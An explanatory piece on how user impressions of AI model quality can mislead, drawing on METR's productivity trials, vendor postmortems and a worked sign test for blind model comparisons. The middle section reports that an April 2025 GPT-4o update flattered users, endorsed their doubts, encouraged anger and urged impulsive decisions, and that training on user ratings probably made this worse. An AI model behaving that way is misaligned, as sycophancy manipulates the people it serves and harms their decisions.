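The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how hard it can be to interpret a wave of bad impressions. According to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), the share of Reddit posts describing a decline in performance rose by 9.3 percentage points after the release. Part of the reason was a fault in the product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the system that chooses a model for each request had broken for part of a day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat reported on a website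 where people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o without knowing which was which, and a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. People who post results aren't a fair sample, but this gives little support to the idea that the new model was clearly worse.

Memory probably distorts impressions too. A model that deletes an important file once in 500 tasks may seem less reliable than one that makes small mistakes every day, because the user remembers the deleted file. This is a reasonable guess based on how people generally remember things, but the experiments above don't test it.

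People may also give their favourite model the tasks it is good at and then credit it with a high success rate. After months with one model, a user has also learned how to phrase requests for it, so a new model gets prompts written for the old one. The experiment with imaginary users suggests this could matter, since rewording the prompts was part of what reversed the judges' preference.

Finally, people like answers that are fluent or agree with them. Voters on Chatbot Arena liked the long, emoticon-filled answers of Meta's experimental Maverick model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Someone who asks two models to review a business plan may think better of the one that praises it.

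### METR's trial: 20% faster by belief, 19% slower by the clock

Evidence about self-assessment comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

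Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not save the easy ones for the AI.

When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

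The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative figure means that AI saved time. To reduce noise, they estimated S with a regression that adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

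| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After the study, the developers believed that a task needing 100 minutes without AI took about 80 minutes with it, but the measurements suggest it took about 119. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

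These developers could estimate time reasonably well in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is much harder to observe because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Someone who switches models and feels more productive likewise never sees how long the same work would have taken with the old model.

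The screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a real benefit but could easily be mistaken for working faster.

The trial has weaknesses. Developers knew when they were using AI, and they timed themselves, although other measures of the outcome gave similar results. Some of the slowdown also seems to come from the setting, since experts on a large, mature project need less help, and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean AI slows down most developers, or that later models would slow down the same developers.

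### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some people refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour also discouraged participation. Participants sometimes worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

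The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what AI tools do for programmers now. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found, in data from 718 firms, that both AI assistants and AI agents raised coding productivity. Not all of that gain led to more finished software, partly because agents' code took longer to review.

But people don't get better at judging how much AI tools help them as the tools improve. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate of the speedup from AI was 3x, while their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x. The gap may arise partly because people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that matter less, such as building an interactive dashboard they didn't need.

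METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Those two cases don't show that the median answer is wrong, and nobody measured the respondents' real gains.

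Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

### When impressions were right and the tests were wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update's standard evaluations generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off.

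OpenAI released the update anyway. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and later called the launch the wrong decision. OpenAI had no evaluation designed to detect sycophancy, so good results on its evaluations did not show whether the model had that fault.

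The testers in this case were right to be uneasy, but the users in the A/B test were also reporting their impressions, and they liked the model. OpenAI had even used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably made the flattery worse. The testers' unease was a good reason to look further before releasing the model, but they hadn't identified the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

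In August 2025, users noticed a fault in Claude before its developer did. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that people began reporting worse answers early that month, but that these reports were at first hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. By late August, the number of reports had led Anthropic to investigate, and it found three separate bugs.

The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% for an hour on 31 August. The second bug could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious errors into code. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

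Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first bug may also have had too small an effect for a benchmark to detect. Even if the 0.8% of requests that were misdirected had all failed, a score of 80% would have fallen by only about 0.6 points, which is less than the 1.8-point standard error of a 500-question test. Users were better placed to notice because once the system had sent someone to the wrong server, it tended to send their next messages there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

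Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the company's products. The model hadn't changed. Users were right that the tool had become worse, but anyone who concluded that Claude had become less capable was wrong. A benchmark run directly on the model would have shown no decline.

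These cases show that users can notice problems nobody has thought to measure. Their impressions are a good source of hypotheses to test, such as "the new version agrees with me too much" or "it has become worse at long files". But we can't tell from these cases how often such complaints are right, because companies publish long explanations when users have found a real fault and have little reason to write one when they haven't.

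### Turning an impression into a small measurement

Suppose a user thinks that a new model writes better summaries than the old one. A fair test takes an afternoon:

1. Collect 30 documents by a fixed rule, such as the last 30 that needed a summary, before trying any of them on the new model.
2. Write down what makes a summary good, for example that it includes the main decision and invents nothing.
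3. Give both models the same prompt for each document, in a fresh conversation.
4. Have a colleague or a short program remove the models' names and shuffle each pair of answers.
5. Choose the better answer in each pair, and reveal the names only after judging all 30.

The fixed rule prevents the user from picking tasks that suit their favourite model, and the written criteria make it harder to reward answers for being charming. Hiding the names keeps the user's expectations from influencing their judgement, unless they recognise a model by its style. The data company Surge AI used a similar method to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversation. Its reviewers saw only "Model A" and "Model B", with the labels reassigned at random for each conversation.

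Hiding the models' names is still necessary when another language model does the judging. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that authorship labels on literary passages biased both human and AI judges.

#### A sign test on 30 pairs

Say the new model wins 21 of the 30 pairs and the old one wins 9. If the models were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, so the question is how often 30 tosses give a split at least this uneven. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences of wins, and 22.96 million of them give the new model 21 wins or more. That is a probability of 2.1%. The old model could have won by the same margin, so the figure doubles:

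p = 2 × 22,964,087 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.043

This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the user has reasonable evidence that the new model is better at these summaries. A score of 20 to 10 would not have been enough (p ≈ 0.10), although many people would feel sure after seeing one model win twice as often as the other.

Ties don't count in this test. If six of the 30 pairs are ties, a result of 18 to 6 gives p ≈ 0.02, but 17 to 7 gives p ≈ 0.06.

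Thirty pairs are enough to detect a strong preference but not a weak one. If the user would prefer the new model's answer 75% of the time in the long run, the test has about an 80% chance of showing it. If the true figure is 60%, the chance is only 18%, and the user would need nearly 200 pairs to raise it to 80%. A result that isn't significant after 30 pairs therefore doesn't mean that the models are equally good, though for many users it does mean that the difference is too small to justify switching.

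The user also has to choose the number of pairs in advance. Someone who checks the tally after every pair and stops when one model is ahead will find a false winner far too often, for the same reason that the best of 20 versions looks better than it is. Testing many questions on the same data causes the same problem. Surge AI's reviewers labelled 13 aspects of each model's personality. With 13 independent sign tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is nearly half. It is safer to choose one main question and treat the rest as ideas for the next test.

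Long projects are harder to compare by having one person use both models, because someone who has already done a project with one model will do it faster with the second. METR's newest design gives everyone the same task and assigns the model at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure is based on how fast the programs ran, so it doesn't depend on how productive anyone felt.
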